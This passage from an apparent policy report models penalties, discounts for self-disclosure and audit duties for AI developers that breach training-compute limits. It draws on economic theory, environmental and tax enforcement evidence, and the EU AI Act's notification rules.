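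Both sides rely on a selective record. The public mostly hears about disclosures that end in a fine, because companies have little reason to publicise a warning letter. This makes disclosure look riskier than it usually is. But if BIS has become stricter since 2025, its older reassurances may no longer be accurate. Troutman Pepper Locke expects companies to handle more violations internally if BIS punishes disclosure more harshly. Annual counts like Britain's, separated into minor and serious cases, would let companies judge how typical Exyte's treatment was.

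## What penalty makes honest self-assessment worthwhile

A company that has found its own violation must weigh the certain consequences of reporting it against the uncertain consequences of keeping quiet. Economists have built simple models of this choice, and of the earlier choices about whether to obey the rule and whether to look for errors. They built these models for crime, pollution and corporate misconduct, so the figures below for AI developers are only illustrations.

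### Detection, fine and gain

Most of this work starts from an article that the economist Gary Becker published in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, treats an offence as an ordinary choice. A person commits it if the expected benefit exceeds what he could get by using his time and money in other ways. For a company that cares only about its average profit or loss, a fine deters a violation if

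p × F > g

Here p is the detection probability (the chance that the authority finds a violation nobody reports), F is the fine and g is the gain from the violation. If p is 0.2 and F is $50 million, the expected fine is $10 million. A developer would obey the limit if it expected to gain $8 million by training past it, but not if it expected to gain $12 million.

The condition describes a deliberate choice, but fines also affect how careful an honest developer is. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit by accident. For $100,000, it can buy software that keeps a running total of its compute and cuts that chance to 1%. The software reduces its expected fine by 0.04 × $10 million, or $400,000, so it is worth buying. If F were $5 million, the saving would be $40,000 and the developer would not buy it.

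An authority can raise the expected fine by increasing either p or F. A higher p costs money for inspectors and equipment, whereas a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, so Becker puts its social cost at about zero. If violators care only about the expected fine, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. A 1% chance of paying $1 billion is also an expected fine of $10 million. But Becker also reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability of conviction deters more than the severity of punishment. In his model, that is true only if offenders like taking risks.

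Nobody knows p, the probability that an unlawful training run is detected, so a developer would act on its own guess. A large secret fine-tuning job may be much harder to find than a pretraining run that fills a data centre.

Becker looked for the combination of detection and punishment that minimises the total loss from offences, enforcement and punishment. Fleury (2019) explains in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* that this leaves an "optimal amount of crime" above zero. Someone who believes that a single unlawful training run could be catastrophic would put that amount very close to zero and spend heavily on enforcement to reach it.

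The model leaves out motives other than money. *Battle for our Souls* (Arlen and Kornhauser, 2022) draws on psychological evidence that people care about others, that law can deter by expressing social condemnation, and that people make most decisions intuitively. An engineer may report an excess because hiding it seems wrong, whatever the value of p. The formulas are most useful for calculating what an authority would need if it could not rely on such motives.

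### A lower fine for developers that report

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, add the option of confessing to a model of this kind. If R is the fine for a violator that reports itself, reporting is cheaper than silence when

R < p × F

In the example, R must be below $10 million. If R is $9.9 million, reporting saves the developer $100,000 on average. Deterrence hardly changes, because the violation now costs $9.9 million for certain instead of $10 million on average.

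Kaplow and Shavell identify two benefits of self-reporting. The authority does not have to detect the violators that report, and those violators face a certain penalty rather than an uncertain one. The first benefit may be small when violations are rare. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 training runs break the rules and the authority keeps p at 0.2 by auditing 200 runs at random. If all 100 violators report, it still has to audit 180 of the other 900 runs to keep p at 0.2. If it stopped auditing, p would fall and developers would have no financial reason to report.

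Setting R is harder when detection probabilities differ. At an R of $9.9 million, a developer with a 5% chance of detection won't report, because its expected fine for staying silent is only $2.5 million. The authority could get that report by lowering R to $2.4 million, but this would weaken deterrence for developers whose violations are easier to detect. One with a 50% chance of detection could then violate the rule, report itself, and pay $2.4 million instead of facing an expected fine of $25 million.

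The model also assumes that violators know what they have done. That is reasonable for a developer that disguised extra training as a separate project, but not for one whose monitoring software undercounted.

### What a fixed discount requires

Authorities usually publish a percentage discount. If d is the discount, the disclosure fine is (1 − d) × F, and the condition for reporting becomes

(1 − d) × F < p × F, or p > 1 − d

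The size of the fine, F, cancels out of the comparison, so with a 50% discount, a developer that weighs only fines reports only if p is above one half. In the example, disclosure costs $25 million and silence costs $10 million on average, so the developer doesn't report. Raising F to $500 million changes the two costs to $250 million and $100 million, which increases the average saving from silence from $15 million to $150 million.

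For the same reason, the removal of the BIS caps in 2024 left this threshold at one half for a company weighing only the penalty ceilings.

| Detection probability | Discount must be more than | Disclosure fine must be below (F = $50 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | $2.5 million |
| 20% | 80% | $10 million |
| 50% | 50% | $25 million |
| 80% | 20% | $40 million |

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offered larger discounts in its 1995 audit policy. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), it waived the "gravity" component of a fine, which reflects the seriousness of the violation, for firms that met all its conditions. It cut this component by 75% for firms that met every condition except finding the problem through a systematic audit programme. On that component alone, a 75% discount makes disclosure worthwhile if p is above 0.25, and a full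 waiver does so at any p above zero.

### Why companies report anyway

The formula predicts that a company with a 20% chance of detection would never disclose to get a 50% discount. Yet British exporters send hundreds of disclosures a year to HMRC, which publishes no fixed discount. Several costs that the formula omits can explain these disclosures.

Mild treatment may matter most. Only about 3% of HMRC's recorded outcomes were settlement offers. If the developer in the example expects a $25 million fine after disclosure with probability m, disclosing costs it m × $25 million on average, which is less than the cost of silence if m is below 40%. This assumes that a developer caught hiding a violation always pays the full fine. HMRC's recorded outcomes also include many minor violations, so a developer with a serious one should expect a probability higher than 3%.

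Penalties for silence work in the same direction. If the authority increases the fine by a share s when a company has deliberately concealed a violation, disclosure is cheaper when

p > (1 − d) / (1 + s)

With a 50% discount, doubling the fine for concealment lowers the necessary p from 0.5 to 0.25, which is still above the developer's p in the example. To make disclosure cheaper for that developer, the authority would have to raise the fine for concealment above $125 million, two and a half times the ordinary fine.

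Informants can also make detection much more likely once people inside the company know about the error. Suppose ten employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the authority. The overall detection probability is then

1 − 0.8 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

That is just high enough for a 50% discount to work. Employees who talk to each other do not act independently, so the true figure could be lower or higher. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, mention several other ways the government can learn of an internal discovery. Prosecutors can subpoena company records, some laws provide bounties for informants, and others make managers personally liable for failing to report certain violations.

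Customers may also punish a cover-up. If the developer would lose K in business when a concealed violation came out, the expected cost of silence is p × (F + K). In the example, this exceeds the $25 million cost of disclosure once K is above $75 million. K has to be larger if the developer would also lose business by reporting itself.

### Errors the developer has not found

A developer can only report what it knows, and finding out costs money. Pfaff and Sanchirico therefore model both whether a firm investigates and what it does with the result. They start from industry's complaint that a firm's internal audit creates evidence the government can use against it. Coors, for example, reviewed its Colorado brewery at considerable cost and discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After the company disclosed the violations, the state sought more than $1 million in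 fines, although it would never have known about them otherwise.

Suppose that a self-audit costs a and finds an error with probability q, and that the developer can no longer correct the error because the run is over. Without an audit, the expected fine is q × p × F. If the developer audits and reports what it finds, it pays a + q × R on average. Auditing is therefore cheaper when

R < p × F − a/q

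This is a simplified form of the condition in Pfaff and Sanchirico's model. If the audit costs $1 million and q is 0.2, then a/q is $5 million and R must be below $5 million. The discount must therefore exceed 90% to make a developer look for an error, compared with 80% to make it report one it already knows about.

| Chance that the audit finds an error | Disclosure fine must be below |
|---|---|
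| 50% | $8 million |
| 20% | $5 million |
| 10% | Zero |
| 5% | Minus $10 million (a payment to the developer) |

Careful developers have the least financial reason to audit, because they expect to find little. This is partly appropriate, since an audit that almost never finds anything may not be worth $1 million to society either. But paying developers to report would be risky. Arlen and Kraakman warn that a firm might encourage violations to profit from them and then collect the reward.

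An authority could easily set R too high without noticing. Suppose the audit leaves memos and spreadsheets that double the chance of detection to 0.4. A developer that finds an error then faces an expected fine of $20 million if it keeps quiet, so it will report the error if R is $15 million. But a developer that thinks ahead will not start the audit, because auditing and reporting would cost it $4 million on average, while remaining ignorant would cost $2 million. The authority would see that every developer that found an error reported it, and might conclude that its discount was working.

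Arlen and Kraakman find the same problem when a company decides whether to monitor its employees. In their example, five employees break the law if the company does not monitor them, and each violation has a one-in-five chance of detection. Monitoring reduces the number of violations to three but raises the chance of detection to one half. Under strict liability, where the company pays for every detected violation however careful it was, its expected fines are:

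- without monitoring: 5 × 1/5 × F = F
- with monitoring: 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F, plus the cost of monitoring

The company will not monitor, however large the fine F is. This result depends on how well monitoring deters violations. If monitoring reduced the number of violations to one, expected fines would fall to 0.5F and the company might well monitor. But Arlen and Kraakman show that even then, a fine high enough to bring about the right amount of monitoring would lead the company to overspend on prevention and produce too little.

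The timing of the audit matters for training runs because a developer that checks its total before crossing the limit can still stop. This fits Pfaff and Sanchirico's assumption that a firm that investigates can also fix what it finds. Suppose stopping would cost $2 million in lost work. With the same audit cost and the same 20% chance of finding a problem, checking costs $1 million + 0.2 × $2 million = $1.4 million on average. Not checking costs $2 million in expected fines, so the developer has a reason to check even if the authority offers no discount.

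### A duty to audit

An authority can penalise developers that fail to monitor themselves, instead of offering ever larger discounts. Arlen and Kraakman add such a penalty to their example. A company that failed to monitor pays a fine of 2M for each detected violation, where M is the cost of monitoring. The company would expect to pay 5 × 1/5 × 2M = 2M in fines if it didn't monitor, but monitoring costs only M, so it monitors.

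A duty to audit could also make a 50% discount work for AI developers. Suppose a developer that audits and reports an error pays $25 million, while one that skipped the audit pays a higher fine N if the authority finds the violation. If the chance of an error is 20%, auditing and reporting costs $1 million + 0.2 × $25 million = $6 million on average. If the authority has a 20% chance of finding an unreported error, skipping the audit costs 0.2 × 0.2 × N on average, which exceeds $6 million once N is above $150 million, or three times the ordinary fine.

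The authority could also fine developers for not auditing a run, whether or not the run was unlawful. If it asked half of all developers for their audit records, a fine of just over $8 million would be enough to make auditing worthwhile. A developer that skipped the audit would then expect to pay just over $4 million for the missing audit and $2 million for a possible violation, slightly more than the cost of auditing and reporting. An inspector can easily see whether an audit report exists but not whether anyone did the work properly, so this fine might mainly produce paperwork.

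Arlen and Kraakman think a developer that has met the duty should still pay something for a violation. If it paid nothing, it would ignore the harm that remained after an adequate audit and would undertake too many risky projects. They favour a "composite" system that sets a high penalty and, for firms that monitor and report, reduces it to the harm divided by the probability of detection.

Pfaff and Sanchirico's benchmark also divides harm by the probability of detection, but it adjusts the fine only for whether the firm investigated. Suppose a violation does $10 million of harm. A developer that did not audit has a detection probability of 0.2 and would pay $10 million / 0.2 = $50 million if caught. One that did audit has a detection probability of 0.4 and would pay $25 million. Both expect to pay $10 million, so the audit no longer increases the expected fine. The developer that audited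 gets the lower fine even if it neither reports nor corrects what it found, which many people would find hard to accept.

A regulator usually cannot observe how hard a firm looked. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest using indirect signs, such as the way in which the authority discovered the violation. In their example, the authority catches 30% of violators that investigated and 15% of those that did not. It finds a revealing internal document in 70% of the cases it catches in the first group but only 20% in the second. The authority can therefore charge less when it finds such a document. Their equations balance if it charges 1⅓ times the harm with a document and 8 times the harm without one:

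- investigated: 0.21 × 1⅓ + 0.09 × 8 = 1
- did not investigate: 0.03 × 1⅓ + 0.12 × 8 = 1

The paper's text gives the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but that figure does not satisfy the equations. Any rule of this kind also needs reliable statistics on how audits affect detection, which a new AI authority would not have.

Another sign is the kind of error. Under what Pfaff and Sanchirico call "inverse negligence", a firm pays extra for a harm it would have corrected if it had looked. The radiology company that trained past its limit would probably pay extra, because a quick recalculation would have shown that it needed to stop. A developer misled by an obscure defect in its chips' counters might not.

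Disclosure is also a sign that a firm investigated, provided its report is truthful. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that a firm could report minor violations to draw attention away from a serious one, or invent a moderate violation without having investigated anything. An AI developer could report a small excess in one run, hoping that auditors would ignore a much larger one in another. Checking every disclosure in detail would guard against this but would use up some of the resources that self-reporting was supposed to save.

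Engineers may doubt a company's promise to check its compute logs, since checking costs money and might uncover an expensive problem. Arlen and Kraakman argue that a legal duty to check also makes the promise more believable, because the company is penalized for breaking it.

The duty has to be reasonably clear. Companies will monitor too little if courts demand too little, and waste money if courts demand too much. Arlen and Kraakman add that uncertainty can distort behaviour even when courts are right on average. US law has nonetheless moved towards duties since 1991, according to *Organizational Misconduct*, and courts and agencies typically judge a company's care by whether it had an internal compliance structure. An AI authority that did the same would have to test whether the structure worked.

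### Deliberate misuse

A low disclosure fine suits honest errors but can make deliberate violations profitable. The developer that expected to gain $8 million from training past the limit complied when the expected fine was $10 million. If the authority lowers the disclosure fine R to $5 million to encourage audits, that developer can exceed the limit, confess immediately and keep $3 million.

To stop this, R must exceed the gain. To encourage audits, R must be below pF − a/q, which is $5 million in the example. If the gain is $8 million, no R can meet both conditions. The authority can still achieve both aims by making every developer that discloses give up its gain as well as pay R. A deliberate violator then ends up worse off by R. Apart from R, an honest developer loses only a profit it was not entitled to. The US Justice Department's disclosure policy already includes such a forfeiture.

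The sums could be far larger at the frontier. If an unlawful run brings in $2 billion and p is 0.2, Becker's condition requires a fine of more than $10 billion. If the authority also confiscates the gain whenever it finds a violation, the condition becomes

p × (F + g) > g, or F > g × (1 − p) / p

The necessary fine falls to $8 billion. Under either version, a developer that could disclose for $5 million and keep its gain would be $1.995 billion better off.

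Forfeiture works only if the authority can measure the gain and recover it. A developer can hand over its revenue and delete the model, but its engineers will remember what they learned, and investors or customers it attracted may stay. If one-tenth of a $2 billion gain escapes forfeiture, a deliberate violator that discloses still profits unless R is at least $200 million. An R that high would also discourage honest developers from auditing, so the authority would probably have to deny the low fine to anyone who knew beforehand that the run was unlawful.

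There is some evidence that very generous terms can backfire. Guerrero and Innes compared US state laws on environmental self-audits and found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it.

### Correcting the harm early

Robert Innes has also studied how reporting can lead to earlier repair, which the basic reporting model leaves out. Violators that report can repair the damage immediately, while those that keep quiet may repair it only if the authority catches them. Suppose a model on an insecure server creates $2 million of expected harm a month. If the authority would have taken a year to find the violation, reporting and fixing the problem after one month prevents $22 million of harm. If the authority would never have found the violation, reporting prevents even more.

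The repair also affects the developer's choice. Let c be the cost of securing the model and tracing its copies, which the developer must pay whenever the authority learns of the violation. Disclosure then costs R + c, and silence costs p × (F + c), so reporting is cheaper when

R < p × F − (1 − p) × c

If the repair cost c is $5 million, the upper limit on R falls from $10 million to $6 million. If the developer also needs a $1 million audit with a 20% chance of finding the error, the limit falls to $1 million. An authority could set R higher if it paid part of the repair cost.

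Early repair may justify a very low R, even one that somewhat weakens deterrence, but only while the developer can still recover or secure every copy of the model.

### Developers that cannot pay

All these conditions assume that the developer can pay. A start-up with $20 million in assets cannot lose more than $20 million, whatever the official fine. If F is $50 million and p is 0.2, silence costs it $4 million on average, while a disclosure fine of $25 million would take everything it has. The 50% discount is worth nothing to such a company, which would report only if R were below $4 million.

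Large developers can reach the same limit when the gain is large enough. A company with $3 billion in assets would risk at most $600 million on average at a detection probability of 0.2, too little to deter a run worth $2 billion. The probability of detection would have to exceed two-thirds before the loss of the whole company outweighed the gain.

An authority could then use other penalties, such as imprisonment or a ban on future training. Becker points out that prison costs taxpayers money as well as harming the offender, whereas a fine is mainly a transfer. Arlen and Kraakman add that a state has to reserve its harshest penalties for the worst offences. If a run of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP already carried the maximum sentence, a developer already over the threshold would have no legal reason to stop before 10²⁶.

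Smaller fines for skipping an audit can help here, because the start-up could pay the $8 million fine but not the $150 million alternative. Arlen and Kraakman also suggest that duties may work better than strict liability when a firm could become insolvent.

### When fines make developers too cautious

Heavy fines for honest error encourage wrongful exclusion. Suppose a developer has taken reasonable care but still believes there is a 5% chance that its run falls outside the class. With p at 0.2 and F at $50 million, relying on the class costs it 0.05 × 0.2 × $50 million = $500,000 in expected fines. If an individual licence would cost only $300,000 in fees and delay, the developer will apply for one, even though 19 out of 20 such applications will be unnecessary.

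A low disclosure fine reduces this over-caution. If the developer expects to discover any error afterwards and pay a $5 million fine for reporting it, relying on the class has an expected cost of $250,000, which is less than the cost of the licence. The developer still has a reason to be careful, because the $100,000 monitoring software that cuts its error rate from 5% to 1% would save it $200,000 in expected fines. These figures assume that later checks are free and reliable. A developer that found only half of its errors would be more inclined to apply for a licence.

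Applying the fine for deliberate misuse to honest developers would have a much stronger effect. If that fine is $10 billion, a developer with a 5% chance of error and a 20% chance of detection faces an expected fine of $100 million. Few developers of small models would take that risk, and many would abandon their projects. The authority therefore needs different fines for honest error and deliberate misuse, and a way to tell them apart.

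Even rare misjudgments about intent would be expensive. Suppose the authority charges $50 million for an honest error and $10 billion for deliberate misuse, but mistakes 2% of the honest errors it detects for deliberate ones. The average fine for an honest error is then

0.98 × $50 million + 0.02 × $10 billion = $249 million

The expected fine for relying on the class rises from $500,000 to about $2.5 million, and four-fifths of the higher figure comes from the risk that the authority will misread the developer's intentions. Halving the ordinary fine would therefore barely lower the expected fine. A dated record of how the developer classified the run would probably lower it much more, if the authority accepted the record as evidence of good faith.

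## Evidence from environmental permits, tax and other self-reporting systems

Export inspectors mostly visit firms that hold a licence, and they prefer those that look risky, so their results can't show how often self-assessments are wrong. Environmental and tax authorities have better evidence because, in a few cases, they or independent researchers have looked for businesses that never filed, or have chosen at random whom to check.

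### Businesses that decide whether a permit covers them

Rain washes metals, oil and chemicals from industrial sites into rivers and the sea. Since 1992, many American businesses whose industrial activities are exposed to rain have needed a stormwater permit. Most use a general permit, which is the American name for a class authorization. The business files a notice and then follows the published conditions. Each business decides for itself whether the rules apply, and the answer depends on facts that no public database contains, such as whether it keeps scrap metal outdoors.

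*Widespread Failure to Comply with U.S. Storm Water Regulations for Industry* (Duke and Shaver, 1999) tested how well California businesses judged whether the storm water rules covered them, about five years after the rules took effect. Duke and Shaver wrote to about 3,600 businesses that had not filed and asked each to determine whether it was covered. They then assessed several samples of about 200 facilities in the Los Angeles region themselves, using telephone interviews and field visits. About a quarter of the operators who claimed that the rules did not apply to them were wrong. More than a third of the businesses never answered the letter, and the field visits suggested that over a quarter of those probably needed a permit too.

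Duke and Shaver also estimated that about half of the manufacturing facilities they had identified needed the permit, and that at most half of those had filed for it.

The one-quarter figure is probably the closest available measure of wrongful inclusion, because someone independent checked the answers and the sample included businesses outside the register. An operator who wrongly says the rules do not apply is in much the same position as a developer who wrongly treats a run as too small to need a licence. But the figure is an estimate. Telephone interviews left the status of many facilities undetermined, and the study did not separate operators who misunderstood the rules from those who deliberately avoided understanding them.

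*Effectiveness of self-identified and self-reported environmental regulations for industry* (Duke and Augustenborg, 2006) still found "highly incomplete compliance" in a comparison of four states. Compliance was better in Texas and Oklahoma than in California and Florida. EPA ran the programme in Florida as well as in Texas and Oklahoma, so the choice of agency can't explain the whole difference.

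A decade later, California still did not know how many businesses its rules covered. Voice of San Diego, a local news outlet, reported estimates from 20,000 to 130,000. About 12,000 businesses were complying, so the compliance rate could have been anywhere from 9% to 60%.

In January 2016, the city of San Diego listed about 2,400 businesses that it believed needed a permit and lacked one. By the end of the year, only about 260 businesses in the city had a permit, and another 110 or so had a certificate stating that they exposed nothing to the rain. But the regional water board, which enforces the rules, called the lists a waste of time. Its staff had visited some of the businesses and found that the rules did not cover them. Outsiders can evidently misclassify businesses too, so each suspected violator still has to be checked.

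The permit and its requirements cost a business an estimated $188,400 over five years, while the no-exposure certificate cost $200 a year. By Becker's condition, if a business without a permit had a 10% chance of detection in that time, the fine would have to exceed $1.88 million to make compliance worthwhile. Some businesses could lawfully avoid the cost by putting a roof over their equipment, which also kept rain off the pollutants. A developer that reduced a training run to fit its class would be doing something similar.

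California has since tied the decision to getting a business licence, which most businesses have to do anyway. According to the California State Water Board's *SB 205 Business License Requirements*, an applicant must, where the rules are relevant, give the number of its permit, its no-exposure certificate or its notice of non-applicability. The city can look the number up in the state's database. The business still classifies itself, but it now has to do so explicitly. A data centre operator could similarly ask for a class registration number before renting out a large block of chips.

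State law also requires regional boards to make reasonable efforts each year to find businesses that have not filed. Once notified, a business has 30 days to obtain coverage, according to the California State Water Board's *Legislative Mandated Reports*. Most enforcement still seems to concern paperwork. Of the 2,855 stormwater enforcement actions the Board counted in fiscal 2024/25, 2,238 (78%) were formal actions over reporting violations and only 84 (3%) were penalties. Regulators can see immediately from a database when a registered business misses a report, but they have to search for unregistered ones. This may give some businesses another reason not to register.

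Registration doesn't guarantee compliance either. WaterWorld's *Program Studies Industrial Compliance with Stormwater Rules* reports that only 67% of inspected facilities in California could produce the required monitoring programme. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Report* states that 96 of the 228 Maryland permit holders that had to monitor their discharges (42%) released unacceptable levels of pollution or broke the permit's terms. The Center campaigns for stricter enforcement, and its figure includes procedural failures as well as pollution.

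### Violation rates from random inspections

In the early 2000s, the EPA inspected randomly chosen facilities to estimate a violation rate, which export authorities are not known to have done. *Next Generation Compliance* (2022), a book about why companies obey or break environmental rules, gives the results for three sectors.

| Sector and rule | Random inspections | Facilities in violation |
|---|---|---|
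| Organic chemical makers, hazardous waste | 112 | 34% (± 8 points) |
| Ethylene oxide makers, toxic air pollution | 67 | 49% (± 5 points) |
| Cities with combined sewers, water pollution | 214 | 61% (± 5 points) |

The percentages include minor violations, so they don't mean that half of these facilities were dangerous. They also measure whether facilities obeyed a rule, which is broader than whether they knew it applied.

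The book explains why an authority cannot get overall violation rates from targeted inspections. If a state with 1,000 facilities inspects 100 that it suspects and finds 25 in violation, the true rate could be anything from 2.5% to 92.5%, because the other 900 could all be lawful or all be unlawful.

EPA concluded that random sampling cost too much to use widely. The exercise added more than $300,000 in direct costs, in 2018 dollars, and took inspectors away from facilities that were more likely to be breaking the law. An AI authority might find sampling more affordable, because there would be far fewer large training runs than factories. But it would not have a complete list of small runs on ordinary computers to sample from.

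### What polluters report about themselves

Large water polluters must report their own violations, whether or not anyone suspects them. About 7,000 "major" dischargers, including refineries and city sewage plants, usually file a report every month. In each year from 2013 to 2021, between 72% and 75% of them declared at least one violation. For many years, 20% to 25% reported violations that EPA classified as significant.

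Companies will admit to violations in large numbers when the law requires regular measurements from all of them. The reported violation rate also seems to depend on how much detail must be supplied. Among smaller dischargers in 2008, the reported rate of serious violations was 60% in states that sent EPA each facility's data and 18% in states that sent only their own summaries. EPA did not accept that facilities in the states that sent summaries were more compliant. An AI authority that collected only certificates stating "this run was within the class" might also see a misleadingly low violation rate.

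Even detailed self-reports may be wrong. In 2021, the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that EPA had no plan to assess the overall accuracy of its water permit data. This limits what anyone can conclude from EPA's (2022) announcement that it and 47 states had halved the rate of significant non-compliance in five years. Facilities may have polluted less, but the rate can also fall when they submit missing reports, since an agency may treat repeated failure to report as a significant violation.

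These statistics also provide little evidence about class authorizations. Of the roughly 335,000 facilities with active water permits in fiscal 2020, only about 47,000 were large enough to need individual permits. Nearly all the others operated under general permits, and the rates above do not cover them.

### Whether disclosure predicts better conduct

To receive penalty discounts under EPA's Audit Policy, a company must discover the violation independently of any inspection or investigation, correct it and take steps to prevent a repeat. Under the policy's 2000 revision, the company has 21 days from discovery to disclose the violation and generally 60 days to correct it. These limits seem better suited to an unlawful AI model that someone could copy than the 180 days BIS allows for a full account of an export violation.

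Companies do not seem to use EPA's self-audit policy for their worst violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations were typically less serious and more likely to concern reporting. Part of the difference could arise because EPA presumably looks for serious violations when it investigates. Companies may also have found serious violations and not disclosed them.

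Repair costs, which the previous section added to the model, could explain why. Suppose a violation costs $20 million to repair, with the same 20% chance of detection and $50 million fine. Staying silent then costs 0.2 × ($50 million + $20 million) = $14 million on average, while disclosing costs $20 million even if EPA waives the whole fine. A missing report costs almost nothing to correct, so a company loses little by disclosing it. The AI equivalent of an expensive repair would be deleting a valuable model.

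Evidence on what happens after disclosure is more encouraging. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied whether companies that reported their own violations were really policing their operations. Companies that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement resources away from these companies, and Toffel and Short conclude that the companies had earned the lighter treatment.

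The result looks less general in an earlier version of the paper. In that 2008 working paper, Toffel and Short found strong evidence of fewer accidental toxic releases and lighter scrutiny by regulators among facilities with clean records, but not among those with worse records. An AI authority should therefore be slow to reduce its audits of developers merely because they have reported themselves, especially since most would have no compliance record when a moratorium began.

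Disclosure was also voluntary, so the facilities that chose it may have been about to improve anyway. A facility that has just hired a better compliance team might both find more old violations and commit fewer new ones. To isolate the effect of disclosure, researchers would need cases where something other than the company's choice determined who disclosed.

Researchers disagree about what makes companies report their own violations. Toffel and Short found that regulators must devote substantial resources to enforcement before firms will take part in self-reporting. Other researchers found no evidence that inspections or enforcement actions increased use of the Audit Policy, but they did find that large companies used it more than small ones. If AI developers followed the same pattern, a disclosure scheme would reveal least about small developers, which an AI authority would already find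 hardest to monitor.

### Measurements that the company does not control

The same industry can comply almost perfectly with one rule and badly with another. *Next Generation Compliance* gives coal-fired power as an example. Under the Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants, fewer than 2% of sources were in violation. Later limits on mercury, which required continuous monitoring, had similarly good results. Yet 18 of the 25 largest coal power companies were sued under a different rule, which requires a plant to improve its pollution controls when it upgrades. EPA sued 16 of them, and an environmental group sued the other two.

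The upgrade rule depended much more on self-classification. Before starting work, a company had to judge whether its project was an upgrade or routine maintenance, and it could save a great deal of money by calling it maintenance. A continuous monitor leaves less to interpret. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a company with dozens of plants could face a lawsuit for getting just one project wrong. Cost also matters, since power companies said that complying with the mercury rule had cost less than a quarter of what EPA expected. Still, the contrast suggests that an AI authority would get better compliance from a measured compute limit than from a class defined by purpose.

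*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment run with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. The authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the rest. Evasion was close to zero on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. The following year, letters threatening an audit led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties reported.

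The same people filled in both parts of the form, so a difference in honesty between taxpayers can't easily explain the gap. The true gap may be larger, because auditors also struggle to find income that left no records. For AI training, a data centre's compute records could serve the same purpose as an employer's report, but a developer that owned its data centre would be more like a self-employed taxpayer.

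*Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (Telle, 2013) studied Norwegian firms that the environmental authority had randomly assigned to different kinds of checks. Firms that audited themselves reported fewer violations than inspectors found at the firms they visited. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the self-auditing firms actually committed fewer violations.

Outside auditors don't prevent misreporting if the company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59%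 did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

The researchers assigned auditors to a random group of plants, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid the auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment can't isolate which mattered most, but it does show that audits described as independent can be unreliable. An AI developer whose run was near the limit would have the same incentive as a Gujarati factory to hire a lenient auditor, and auditors would have the same incentive to go along with it.

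### What depends on many repeated filings

People report more accurately when someone else also measures what they report, as in Danish tax reporting and Gujarat's audits. When businesses must first decide whether a rule applies to them, many never file, as with California's stormwater rules and the Japanese exporters that never classified their goods. Neither pattern seems to depend on a particular country or industry, so both are reasonable guides to AI training.

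Evidence about fines is harder to transfer to AI training. Shimshack and Ward (2002) found that fines reduced violations by water polluters much more than milder measures did, while additional inspections had only a weak effect. They later found that enforcement also led plants to pollute less than the law allowed. This is rational when discharges vary by chance, since a plant that aims exactly at the limit will often exceed it. A developer unsure of its chips' utilization has a similar reason to plan a smaller training run.

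But these plants file the same measurements again and again, which gives them many chances to learn and gives the authority many chances to notice a problem. It also affects how violation rates look. Shimshack and Ward report that about 98% of plants met the limit for suspended solids, which seems to contradict the finding that nearly three-quarters of major dischargers declare a violation each year. Both can be true. If a plant has a 2% chance of exceeding each of five limits in any month, and the chances are independent, its probability of at least one violation in a year is

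1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 70%

A frontier developer might classify only three large runs a year. With a 2% chance of error in each, it would have a clean record in 94% of years. A careless developer with a 10% chance of error would still have one in 73% of years, so even a perfect audit of every run would usually fail to tell them apart. Over 60 filings, the careless developer would almost certainly make at least one error. An authority could get closer to that number of filings by requiring daily compute readings during a run, but these would not show whether the developer had described the run's purpose correctly.

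## How AI developers have classified and reported themselves so far

Some AI developers already have to judge which category they fall into, either under European law or under safety policies that they write and that California law requires them to follow. These cases show how developers use this power and how long it takes for anyone else to learn of a problem. They don't show how often developers would misjudge whether a training run belongs to a permitted class, because none of these rules determines whether a developer may train a model.

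### Notifying the European Commission

The EU AI Act gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP, starting when the model meets the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). The notification must include the information that shows the model qualifies.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of part of the Act's explanatory text, notes that providers plan their compute in advance, so the second trigger will usually come before the first. Suppose a provider plans a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a steady rate over 100 days. The run crosses the threshold on day 50, but the two weeks start when the provider settles the plan, so the notification may be due before training begins. If the provider instead plans 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and decides on day 80 to extend the run by a quarter, the two weeks start with that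 decision.

A provider that disagrees with its model's classification can send arguments with its notification to show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission may reject these arguments. Once the Commission has designated a model, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and it needs new evidence. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified it about, according to the text of the chapter published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models.

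A moratorium could use most of this procedure but would need a different rule for what happens during a dispute. An EU provider may keep training while it disputes its classification, but under a moratorium a developer would presumably have to stop first. A six-month wait could then cost the developer more than the run was worth.

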